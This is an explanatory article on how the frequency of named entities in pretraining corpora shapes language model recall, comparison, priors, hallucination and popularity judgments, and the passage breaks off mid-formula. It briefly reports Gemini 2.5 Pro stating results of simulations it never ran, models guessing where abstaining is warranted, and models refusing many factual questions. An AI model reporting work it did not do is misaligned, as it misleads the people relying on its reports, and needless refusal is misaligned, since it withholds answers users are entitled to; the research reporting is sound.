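# How the frequency of named entities in training data affects language model reasoning

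## Named entities, mention counts and what a model learns from them

A named entity is a specific person, place, organisation, work or product with a proper name, such as Luxembourg, Elvis Costello or the *New York Times*. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn about named entities from a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. This text mentions a few entities hundreds of millions of times and most hardly at all. The imbalance affects which facts a model can recall, how it compares two entities, and what it guesses about an entity when it has little information. Researchers try to establish when a model's answer follows the evidence and when it merely follows the number of mentions. Strong evidence usually settles the answer, but ambiguous or missing evidence leaves room for associations learned in training to influence it.

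### How facts get into the weights

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Software first splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that follows, the loss is −log *p*. The training procedure then shifts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that would have made *p* larger. This happens over trillions of tokens. A model comes to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" because that association made some of its training text easier to predict. A model's stored knowledge of an entity is what it can say about that entity from its weights alone, with no document in the prompt.

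A model gets little practice with facts that rarely appear in its training corpus. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that a fact's average contribution to the weight updates is proportional to its share of the corpus, and that later updates from more common material can overwrite what the model learned from it.

For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and resumed pretraining with invented passages added, including one about a "Zorgon-Calidus government" on Mars. In the main runs they inserted each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. The probability of the key phrase jumped after every insertion and then fell. Between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂ after the peak, the share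 of the gain that survived dropped by about *a* · log(*t*₂/*t*₁), with *a* between 0.14 and 0.26 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", beyond which the gap between encounters is so long that each gain vanishes before the next one, and no amount of further training at that rate will help. They extrapolated the threshold from the fitted line and did not follow a rare fact through a whole pretraining run, but it would explain why rare facts stay unlearned rather than just being learned later.

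The wording of mentions matters as well as their number. Verbatim repeats raised the probabilities more than paraphrases did, but the gains from verbatim repeats faded faster, and the probabilities were similar by the end of the experiment.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented individuals, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was across the whole population. Their performance then stalled at exactly the score an ideal guesser would get from those statistics alone, for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of individuals. Only afterwards did the models begin to link attributes to names. A model trained on too few mentions of a person to get past this stall can still answer from the population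 statistics.

A model's weights can also store only a limited amount of information. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured raw memorisation instead and found 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters can store less than 2 gigabytes of factual knowledge.

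Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) summarise the usual three-stage account of how models recall facts in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. Early layers gather the pieces of a name at its last token. Feed-forward layers, which process one token position at a time, then load the entity's attributes there. Finally, the model retrieves the relevant attribute at the end of the prompt. But in their own experiments on two 8-billion-parameter models, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and usually had at least one backup route. Models also differ in which layers they rely on. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traces recall in the Qwen models chiefly to early attention layers, which move information between tokens.

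### How uneven the mentions are

The training corpus of OLMo-2, a later model in the same open series, contains about 441 million mentions of China and about 6.8 million of Luxembourg, a ratio of 65 to 1. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts. The gap is wider across all 215 countries and territories, where the most mentioned has 8,600 times as many mentions as the least. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all counts are equal and approaches 1 when a single item has everything, is 0.772.

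Chan and colleagues call this distribution Zipfian, after the linguist George Zipf. In a Zipfian distribution, the item at rank *r* occurs roughly 1/*r*ˢ times as often as the item at rank 1, with *s* close to 1. The second item occurs about half as often as the first, the hundredth about a hundredth as often, and a great many items almost never occur.

Countries are well documented, but most entities are far more obscure. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) studied whether models accept the same fact stated in either direction. To count entity mentions, they searched Dolma, an open corpus of 11 terabytes, for the entities in Wikidata5M, a subset of the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Although somebody had thought each of these entities worth a database entry, about two thirds of those with English names occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and only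 about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times.

"Rare" has no agreed meaning in this literature. He et al. define their lowest band as under 1,000 mentions, while other studies use the bottom of whatever sample they drew, so every claim about rare entities needs a stated threshold.

### Counting mentions

An entity's mention count is the number of times it occurs in the corpus under any of its names. The simplest way to get it is to list the names, search for each and add up the matches. Chan and colleagues did this with names such as "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S."; He and colleagues used the aliases in Wikidata5M.

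Names are ambiguous. One listed alias of the United States, for example, is "us". For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) had GPT-4.1 remove every alias that commonly refers to something else. This removes false matches but also some true ones. Without such a filter, mentions of a celebrity are also counted for an obscure person with the same name.

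String search also misses every mention that uses no name. An article about a quarterback may call his club "the Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", and a few lines later use "Buffalo" for the city. To sort these out, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, combined three sources on English Wikipedia:

- hyperlinks, which human editors placed;
- entity linking, in which a program decides from context which entity a name refers to;
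- coreference resolution, which ties phrases such as "the team" back to an earlier name.

For a given entity, more than 97% of the passages retrieved using the annotations were correct, while the precision of string search fell as low as 27%. The method is hard to scale because annotation requires so much computation. It took eight high-end processors five days to annotate this corpus, and the OLMo-2 corpus is about a thousand times larger.

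Entity linkers that need less compute can cover more text but miss rare entities. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, ran one over the Pile, an open corpus of roughly 300 billion tokens, to separate the count of an entity from the count of each of its names. The distinction matters because a model that answers a question about Pelé correctly may fail when the question calls him Edson Arantes do Nascimento. They had to drop every name for which the linker found no mention, and kept 4,284 of 30,560 test items. The dropped names probably include many of the rarest.

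String search remains the practical choice for trillions of tokens, and it needs an index, such as a suffix array. A suffix array lists the starting positions of a text's suffixes in alphabetical order. For "banana", the sorted suffixes are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*, so the suffix array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Every occurrence of a search string is the beginning of some suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other, so a program can count the occurrences by finding only the first and last of them. In "banana", the search string *ana* occurs twice because it begins two neighbouring suffixes, *ana* and *anana*.

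Suffix arrays take up a lot of space, about six times the size of the text in one large implementation. The FM-index saves space by keeping only a sample of the array and replacing the rest with a compressed record of the character just before each sorted suffix. It searches for a name from the last character to the first. To count *ana* in *banana*, it starts with the three suffixes that begin with *a*. The characters before them are *n*, *n* and *b*, so two can be extended to *na*. The characters before those two are both *a*, which gives a count of two. The number of steps depends on the length of the name and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text this way, including the Pile, and the index was 44% of the size of the text. On Dolma, He and colleagues looked up 100 entities in 20 minutes, while a plain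 scan of the files took 20 hours.

Counting entity mentions requires access to the training text, which most developers do not publish, so much of the research relies on a few open corpora. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, and the OLMo models on Dolma and its successors, so researchers can compare a model's answers with the text it was trained on. Even then, the corpus used for counting may not exactly match the training data. He et al. tested OLMo-2 models but took their counts from version 1.7 of Dolma, whereas OLMo-2's main pretraining used a different mixture.

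### What popularity proxies miss

When the training corpus is closed, researchers use an entity's popularity as a proxy for its mention count, usually measured by views of its Wikipedia page. The accuracy of this proxy depends heavily on the entities studied. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) compared popularity scores with counts in the Pile for 525 concepts and found a rank correlation of 0.814, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views with name counts in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and found a correlation of 0.351. Another proxy, the number of times an entity appears in Wikidata, had a correlation of only 0.255 with counts in Dolma, according to He and colleagues.

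Mozafari and colleagues counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo training data. Page views tracked mentions well across all 2,000 entities, with an average rank correlation of 0.755, but the correlation fell to 0.10 among the least mentioned entities and to 0.003 among the least mentioned people. The sample holds only the 200 most and the 200 least mentioned entities of each type, so a proxy that only separates famous entities from obscure ones would still score well overall. Correlations also shrink within any narrow range of mention counts, which could explain part of the drop. Still, page views are almost no help in predicting which of two obscure people the corpus mentions more.

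This is partly because the two measure different things. Page views record what readers looked up during the years a researcher chooses, and interest can surge after the training data ends. Mozafari and colleagues therefore stopped their page-view count at the end of 2024.

Proxies and true mention counts are also limited because they describe the entity rather than a particular fact about it. A corpus may name a famous bridge thousands of times but give its opening year in only a few of those passages. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found wrong-answer rates of 37 to 47% on questions about founding years, compared with less than 1% on capitals, and suggests that each fact has to reach its own mention threshold.

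### Three tasks and three states of the evidence

The number of times an entity is mentioned in training data can affect a model's answer in different ways, depending on the type of question. The simplest questions require only recall, such as the year a bridge opened, and the model either has stored that fact or hasn't.

Other questions require reasoning from stored facts. To say whether France or Brazil is larger, a model should retrieve the two areas and compare them, and it can fail at either step. It can also skip both steps and pick the name that appeared more often in its training data, a shortcut known as the frequency heuristic. Here the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because Brazil is larger but the OLMo-2 corpus mentions it 67.3 million times and France 211.5 million times. The shortcut would be right for many other pairs, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more, so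 a correct answer alone does not show how the model reached it.

In other tasks, the prompt supplies the evidence, such as a contract or a news report, and the model has to judge from that. Stored knowledge may help or interfere. Researchers can separate the ability to recall facts from the ability to use supplied evidence by removing one of them. The models in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) were trained on text in which placeholders replaced most names. Their accuracy on factual questions without a document stayed close to chance at every model size, even though 10 to 13% of the name mentions remained in the text.

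In all these tasks, evidence means anything that bears on the right answer in the particular case, such as a stored fact, a passage in the prompt or the style of an unsigned text. It can be strong, ambiguous or absent. A concert ticket that reads "Elvis Costello, Saturday, 8 p.m." is strong evidence that Costello is playing, regardless of Elvis Presley's greater fame.

Suppose a friend mentions having listened to "Elvis" all week. The name fits both Elvis Presley and Elvis Costello, but most people would assume Presley. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build databases of facts from text, uses the same two names to argue that, because the web has about ten times as much about Presley, a program given only the first name should start out favouring him. A prior is an answer favoured in this way, before weighing the evidence in the particular case. This prior is sensible, but it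 will be wrong when the friend means Costello.

When a model is asked about a person its training corpus never mentions, it has no evidence about that person and can rely only on its prior. The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained began making confident predictions about such people as soon as they had learned facts about the individuals in their data, whereas a cautious system would decline to answer.

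## What theory predicts about priors and weak evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, determines how much a prior should count against the evidence. For two possible answers, A and B, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable A is than B before anyone looks at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is right than if B is right. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account.

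If A is famous and B is obscure, the prior odds might favour A by 20 to 1. A document that is 1,000 times more probable if the answer is B changes the odds to 20 × 1/1,000, or 50 to 1 in favour of B, easily outweighing the prior. If the document is only 3 times more probable under B, the odds become 20 × 1/3, or about 6.7 to 1 in favour of A. A then remains the better answer even though the document favours B, provided that the prior odds were correct.

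The 20 to 1 prior may be wrong. The corpus might mention A 20 times as often as B even though A is the right answer only twice as often in cases like this one. With prior odds of 2 to 1, the same weak document puts B ahead by 1.5 to 1. A model that started from 20 to 1 would wrongly choose A with 87% confidence, even if it read the document correctly. With the strong document, the mistaken prior would not change the answer, because B wins from either starting point.

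Relying on a prior is therefore sound when the prior matches the base rate, which is how often each answer is right for the kind of question asked. Mention counts can approximate that rate, since most people who say "Elvis" mean Presley. But they are a poor guide to who is playing at a small club, where most musicians are obscure. In some tasks, outside knowledge should not be used at all. If the question is whether a contract names a guarantor, even an accurate prior about who usually guarantees such contracts should not affect the answer.

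Several weak pieces of evidence can together outweigh a strong prior. Independent likelihood ratios multiply, so three independent clues that each favour B by 3 to 1 together favour B by 27 to 1, enough to overturn a prior of 20 to 1 against B.

### How a likely answer displaces the correct one

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used Bayes' rule to predict where language models would fail. A model trained on next-word prediction looks for the output with the highest probability given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

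P(input | output) × P(output)

The likelihood measures how well an output fits the input, and the prior measures how probable the output is as text, regardless of the input. If only one output fits, the prior should not matter. But a model's estimate of fit is rarely perfect, so several outputs remain plausible, and the more probable text has an advantage.

To test this, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks with a single correct answer, including decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words. In another test, the researchers changed one word in ordinary sentences, and both models produced the more probable version more often than the correct one. For example, when the correct decoding contained "a bridge of their owl",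 GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl".

The errors were larger on ciphers that are rare online. When decoding messages with a shift of 10, GPT-4 often produced well-known sayings, and once the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. It had not learned this cipher well, so its output depended mostly on the prior and very little on the input. Not every mistake fits this explanation. GPT-4 also turned "decision" into "decryption", a much rarer word, apparently because the instructions had mentioned ciphers.

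These models are now several generations old, but the effect persisted in OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. These cipher experiments varied the probability of whole sentences, not of particular names. Frequently mentioned names are also probable text, so the same mechanism could favour them, but only tests with names can establish how strongly.

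Priors have more influence when evidence is weak, so ambiguous text can expose them. In *Introducing RoséBench*, a June 2026 blog post, Kucharski gave several models 70 statements about roses and 30 about rosé wine, all spelled "rose", and asked how many were about wine. One statement was "The rose color looked delicate rather than bold". Some models counted far more statements as wine than others did, which Kucharski attributes to different priors. But miscounting could produce the same totals. In a second list, where most statements were ambiguous, the estimates also shifted with the order of the statements, which a fixed prior cannot explain.

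### How far models follow Bayes' rule

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that a model should behave like a system that computes a prior and a likelihood, not that it actually computes them. Other researchers have tested this resemblance directly.

One test of Bayesian reasoning is to ask a model for its prior, its likelihoods and its posterior, and check whether the three agree. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) did this with GPT-4o and a Claude model, repeating an experiment first run on people. The stated posteriors were broadly accurate, but their deviations from Bayes' rule were statistically significant. In over 95% of cases, the likelihood ratios were infinite because the models treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two answers. Such evidence outweighs any prior, so the test reveals little about how models combine a prior with weak evidence.

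*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures the correlation between the changes in log odds that Bayes' rule predicts and those a model makes. This measure works for evidence of any strength. Bayes' rule adds the log of the likelihood ratio to the prior log odds, so the model's log odds should change by that amount. A model that always made half the correct change would still get a perfect correlation, so the measure can miss consistent underreaction to evidence.

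Part of the case against the Bayesian view comes from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which concludes that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, is not Bayesian. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions must have the martingale property, which means they may not drift in a predictable direction. Suppose a model has seen some coin tosses and puts the chance of heads at 70%. If it then generates more tosses from its own predictions and learns from them, its estimate may rise or fall, but on average it should stay at 70%. The models tested broke this rule, and their uncertainty did not shrink as it should with more data. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), these experiments used controlled synthetic data, not questions of fact.

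More recent work suggests that how well models combine priors with evidence depends largely on whether they reason before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models in invented worlds with eight classes of protein. The models were given the prior probabilities, the rules linking classes to measurements, and the results of up to six experiments. When they had to answer at once, they ended up putting at least 30 percentage points less probability on the correct class than an exact Bayesian calculation did. With reasoning switched on, recent models came close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's output identified the need for simulation but reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation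 and matched the Bayesian calculation.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities were consistent. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. When they asked such questions in separate chats, the answers were usually inconsistent in more than half the cases. Within a single chat, Gemini's inconsistency rate fell to 10%. A model may therefore have no single prior about an entity that holds across conversations.

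In the protein experiments, the prompt gave every prior and likelihood. Questions about named people seldom include either, so the model must draw both from what it learned in training. Reasoning can help the model multiply them more accurately, but if mention counts lead it to start from odds of 20 to 1 when the base rate is 2 to 1, it will still reach the wrong answer.

### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

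Evidence is weakest when the training data contains nothing about a fact. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often a model should hallucinate in this case, meaning state a plausible falsehood as fact. They base their argument on the singleton rate, the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of statements of fact.

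Suppose a corpus contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty are about five celebrities, and the other twenty are about twenty people who appear once each. The singleton rate is 20/100, or 20%. This rate is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement would give a birthday not yet in the corpus, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared at all.

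A model is calibrated if its probabilities are right on average, so that a group of statements to which it gives equal probability is as common in real text as it predicts. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. If about 20% of real birthday statements are absent from the training data, then about 20% of the birthday statements a calibrated model generates must also be absent from it. But the model cannot distinguish a new person's true birthday from the 364 wrong dates, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

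Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the singleton rate, *E* the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, *N* the number of training examples and *δ* a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, *E* is 364. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second and third terms come to about half a percentage point each, and the error rate must be at least 19%, less any miscalibration. With a million examples, the third term alone is almost 12 points and the guarantee shrinks to under 8%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be raised much.

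The theory uses facts that occur once in the training data only to estimate how many facts a model has never seen. In the theory, a model can memorise these facts perfectly. Real models do worse, since Chang and colleagues found that what a model gains from seeing a fact once soon fades.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination with real data.
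- The facts are arbitrary, so no rule or pattern connects them. This suits birthdays, but an obscure person's name may offer a clue to nationality.
- Questions arise in the same proportions as in the training data. A user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors than the bound implies.

Controlled training experiments broadly support the theory. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports simulations in which hallucination rose with the share of facts that occurred only once. Models also seldom get national capitals wrong, which is consistent with the bound because capitals appear many times and their singleton rate is close to zero.

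Models have often invented references to books and articles, which is harder to explain. Most references appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to invent them. Possible causes include limited capacity and failure to retrieve facts that the model has stored. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each and attributed many of the errors of models such as GPT-5 to failed recall, which the singleton rate cannot predict.

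Facts seen only once in training may also help models make discoveries. The original proof treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, but in science some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained two models on chemical formulas, varying the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. They then asked the models for materials that had entered a public database after the training data ended. The models identified more of these materials when the training data contained more one-off combinations, even when the total number of combinations stayed fixed. A similar experiment with DNA sequences gave the same result. However, on held-out materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, hallucinations rose along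 with correct discoveries. Repeating the training data three or five times worsened calibration and made the relationship disappear.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

The bound on hallucination applies to calibrated models, such as those that have only been pretrained. A program that answers from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and developers can train a chatbot to behave more like that. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers measure progress discourages this training.

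Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so a model scores highest by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

This kind of scoring also rewards models for relying on priors. A model that knows nothing about a particular person scores best by giving the most common answer for people of that kind. Badhe and colleagues describe the same incentive in pretraining, where a model may reduce its loss by predicting that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

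The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses three and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but with a penalty of three points all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

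## Studies that count mentions and measure accuracy

The most direct method is to count how often something occurs in the training text, ask a model about it, and see whether accuracy rises with the count. Early studies that did this used numbers rather than names.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile and gave arithmetic problems to three models trained on it. A typical question was "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second from 1 to 50. GPT-J, the largest of the three with 6 billion parameters, was over 20 percentage points more accurate with 24 than with 23, which is less common in the corpus. A system that has learned to multiply should do equally well with both.

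With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 points higher when the first number was in the most common tenth than when it was in the least common tenth. On addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. The gap was very small for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. Frequency therefore mattered most where the model had no reliable method. Even the least common numbers occurred millions of times, so lack of exposure cannot be the whole explanation. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, so part of the gap may come from difficulty.

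### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to named entities in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question, they used an entity linker to count the documents that mentioned both the entity asked about and the answer, since a document that mentions both Dante and Florence, for example, is fairly likely to include where Dante was born. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

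The number of documents that mention both the entity asked about and the answer is only a rough measure of how many documents help answer a question. Kandpal and colleagues read one such document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The joint count was still more informative than counting mentions of either entity alone. Among questions with fewer than five joint documents, accuracy did not correlate with the count for the entity asked about or the count for the answer.

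Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by looking at how accurately human annotators had answered Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into Google. The annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate. Because the annotators had the Wikipedia text in front of them, this shows that the rare questions are not harder to understand, but it leaves open whether the facts are harder to learn.

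A retraining experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did badly on questions that had few. The first model must have learned many of its answers from the deleted text. However, the experiment only compares keeping all the relevant documents with keeping none, so it does not show how accuracy changes in between. The deletions also removed about 30% of the corpus, and the second model trained for correspondingly fewer steps, which could account for some of the drop.

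Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more data or larger models would solve the problem. They counted relevant documents in five corpora that had been collected in different ways, and the counts had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so adding another corpus mostly adds text about the same things. BLOOM's accuracy on rare questions (under 100 relevant documents) rose steadily with the logarithm of its size, but at that rate a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy.

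Supplying relevant text in the prompt worked much better. When the prompt included the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose most on questions about the rarest facts, and the models did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. Adding three paragraphs found by an ordinary keyword search also helped at every level of rarity, although the search found the right paragraph somewhat less often for rare facts.

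### Retrieving text only for rare entities

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, asked when this kind of search, called retrieval, is worth doing. They built PopQA, which has 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata in 16 categories, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and used monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for popularity. The best of their ten models, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly from stored knowledge.

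On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, model size made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model got 15% right, a 20-billion-parameter model 16% and GPT-3 19%. The larger models' gains were mostly on popular entities. Popularity also mattered less for some kinds of question than for others. Accuracy on questions about directors rose with page views, but accuracy on questions about the country where something is located was high at all levels of popularity. This is probably because names often hint at the country, so a correct answer about an obscure entity may be a good guess.

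Retrieval raised GPT-3's overall accuracy by about 7 points. It corrected a wrong answer on 17% of questions but turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in only 14% of these new errors. Most of the new errors were on questions about popular entities, where GPT-3 was already accurate without retrieval.

Mallen and colleagues therefore set a popularity threshold for each category and retrieved text only for entities below it. The best version had GPT-3 write its own background passage for the popular entities. It reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than any single method applied to every question. Selective retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. Models under 10 billion parameters gained little, because they needed retrieval for almost every question. Page views work well enough here because the system only has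 to tell famous entities from obscure ones.

### How current models do on rare entities

These models are now several generations old. GPT-4 correctly answered only 48% of questions about the most popular entities in the general-knowledge part of *Head-to-Tail* (2023), and did worse on less popular ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The two tests are not comparable, and the newer one does not group its questions by entity popularity.

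*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* sorts its questions into seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions in the sixth tier correctly. In the seventh, which includes computer scientists whose work hardly anyone has cited, the best models answered about 22 to 28% correctly, and some of those answers were lucky guesses. The results also help reconcile the two early findings about model size. In the middle tiers, open models gained 22 to 30 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, in line with the steady rise that Kandpal and colleagues saw. In the seventh tier they gained about 2 points, close to the flat trend in PopQA. Newer models did not know more than older ones of the same size.

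The tiering is partly circular, though. A question's tier depends on which of six reference models is the smallest to answer it correctly, so larger models are bound to do better on the higher tiers, regardless of mention counts.

Much of the remaining weakness on rare entities is a failure to recall facts that the model has stored. Google Research counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it, two asked in reverse. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63% of the stored rare facts and 85% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning before answering added 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. All of these facts come from Wikipedia articles,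 so the rare ones are rare only by Wikipedia's standards.

Reasoning helps much less with facts that a model has not stored. In the same experiments, it recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that models had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, its benefit disappeared in the seventh tier. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models on entity linking in several languages and found that reasoning made no significant difference on rare entities unless the model could also search for information. Those results cover models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which had probably stored few rare facts.

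Accuracy scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. On the 1,000 factual questions in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% when given no further instruction. Epoch AI now tells models that wrong guesses are not penalized, which cut the average refusal rate from 15% to under 1%. Without such an instruction, a cautious model can score as if it knew less than it does. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9 points below Opus 4.5 on *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which gives no credit for refusals, probably because it refused more often.

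A model can also recall only part of what has been written about a subject. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, some websites give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The three strongest models failed completely on fewer than 3% of the questions, but they gave both versions only about half the time. More documents supporting the common version made a model more likely to recall anything at all, while more documents supporting the less common version made it more likely to give both. The questions came from web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected, so the pages are obscure, but some of the entities, like Mother Teresa, are very famous.

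A model can recall more facts about popular entities but be less accurate about them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 entities into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata. GPT-5.4 covered 34% of the known facts about entities in the two less popular groups and 47% in the most popular. But the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62% as popularity rose, possibly because it ventured more details about famous entities. The pattern differed between models.

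### Whether judgments of fame follow mention counts

Mozafari and colleagues tested whether two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, judge entities to be more popular when the training data mentions them more often. Using the 2,000 entities whose mentions they had counted, they asked the models to score each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and, separately, to choose the more popular of two entities. They then used a statistical model to turn the pairwise choices into a ranking. The pairwise rankings correlated more strongly with mention counts than the direct scores did, especially for the smaller model (0.737 against 0.614). The table gives the average rank correlation with mention counts for the pairwise rankings and for Wikipedia page views.

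| Entities | Page views | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| 200 least mentioned of each type | 0.101 | 0.283 | 0.308 |
| 200 most mentioned of each type | 0.408 | 0.450 | 0.509 |

The correlations in the top row are high mainly because the sample holds only the two extremes. A ranking that separated famous entities from obscure ones but ordered each group at random would already give a correlation of 0.75. The other two rows are a better measure of how finely the models track mention frequency in the corpus. Among the rarest entities, the correlation was weak and varied by type. It was about 0.5 for products but only about 0.14 for people, so the models were poor at identifying which of two obscure people their training data mentioned more.

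Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow mention counts more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Testing this requires the correlation between the judgments and page views, but their main results compare each of them only with mention counts. The published figures barely constrain the missing one. If *r* is the correlation between judgments and mention counts and *s* the correlation between page views and mention counts, the correlation between judgments and page views must lie within

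*rs* ± √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²))

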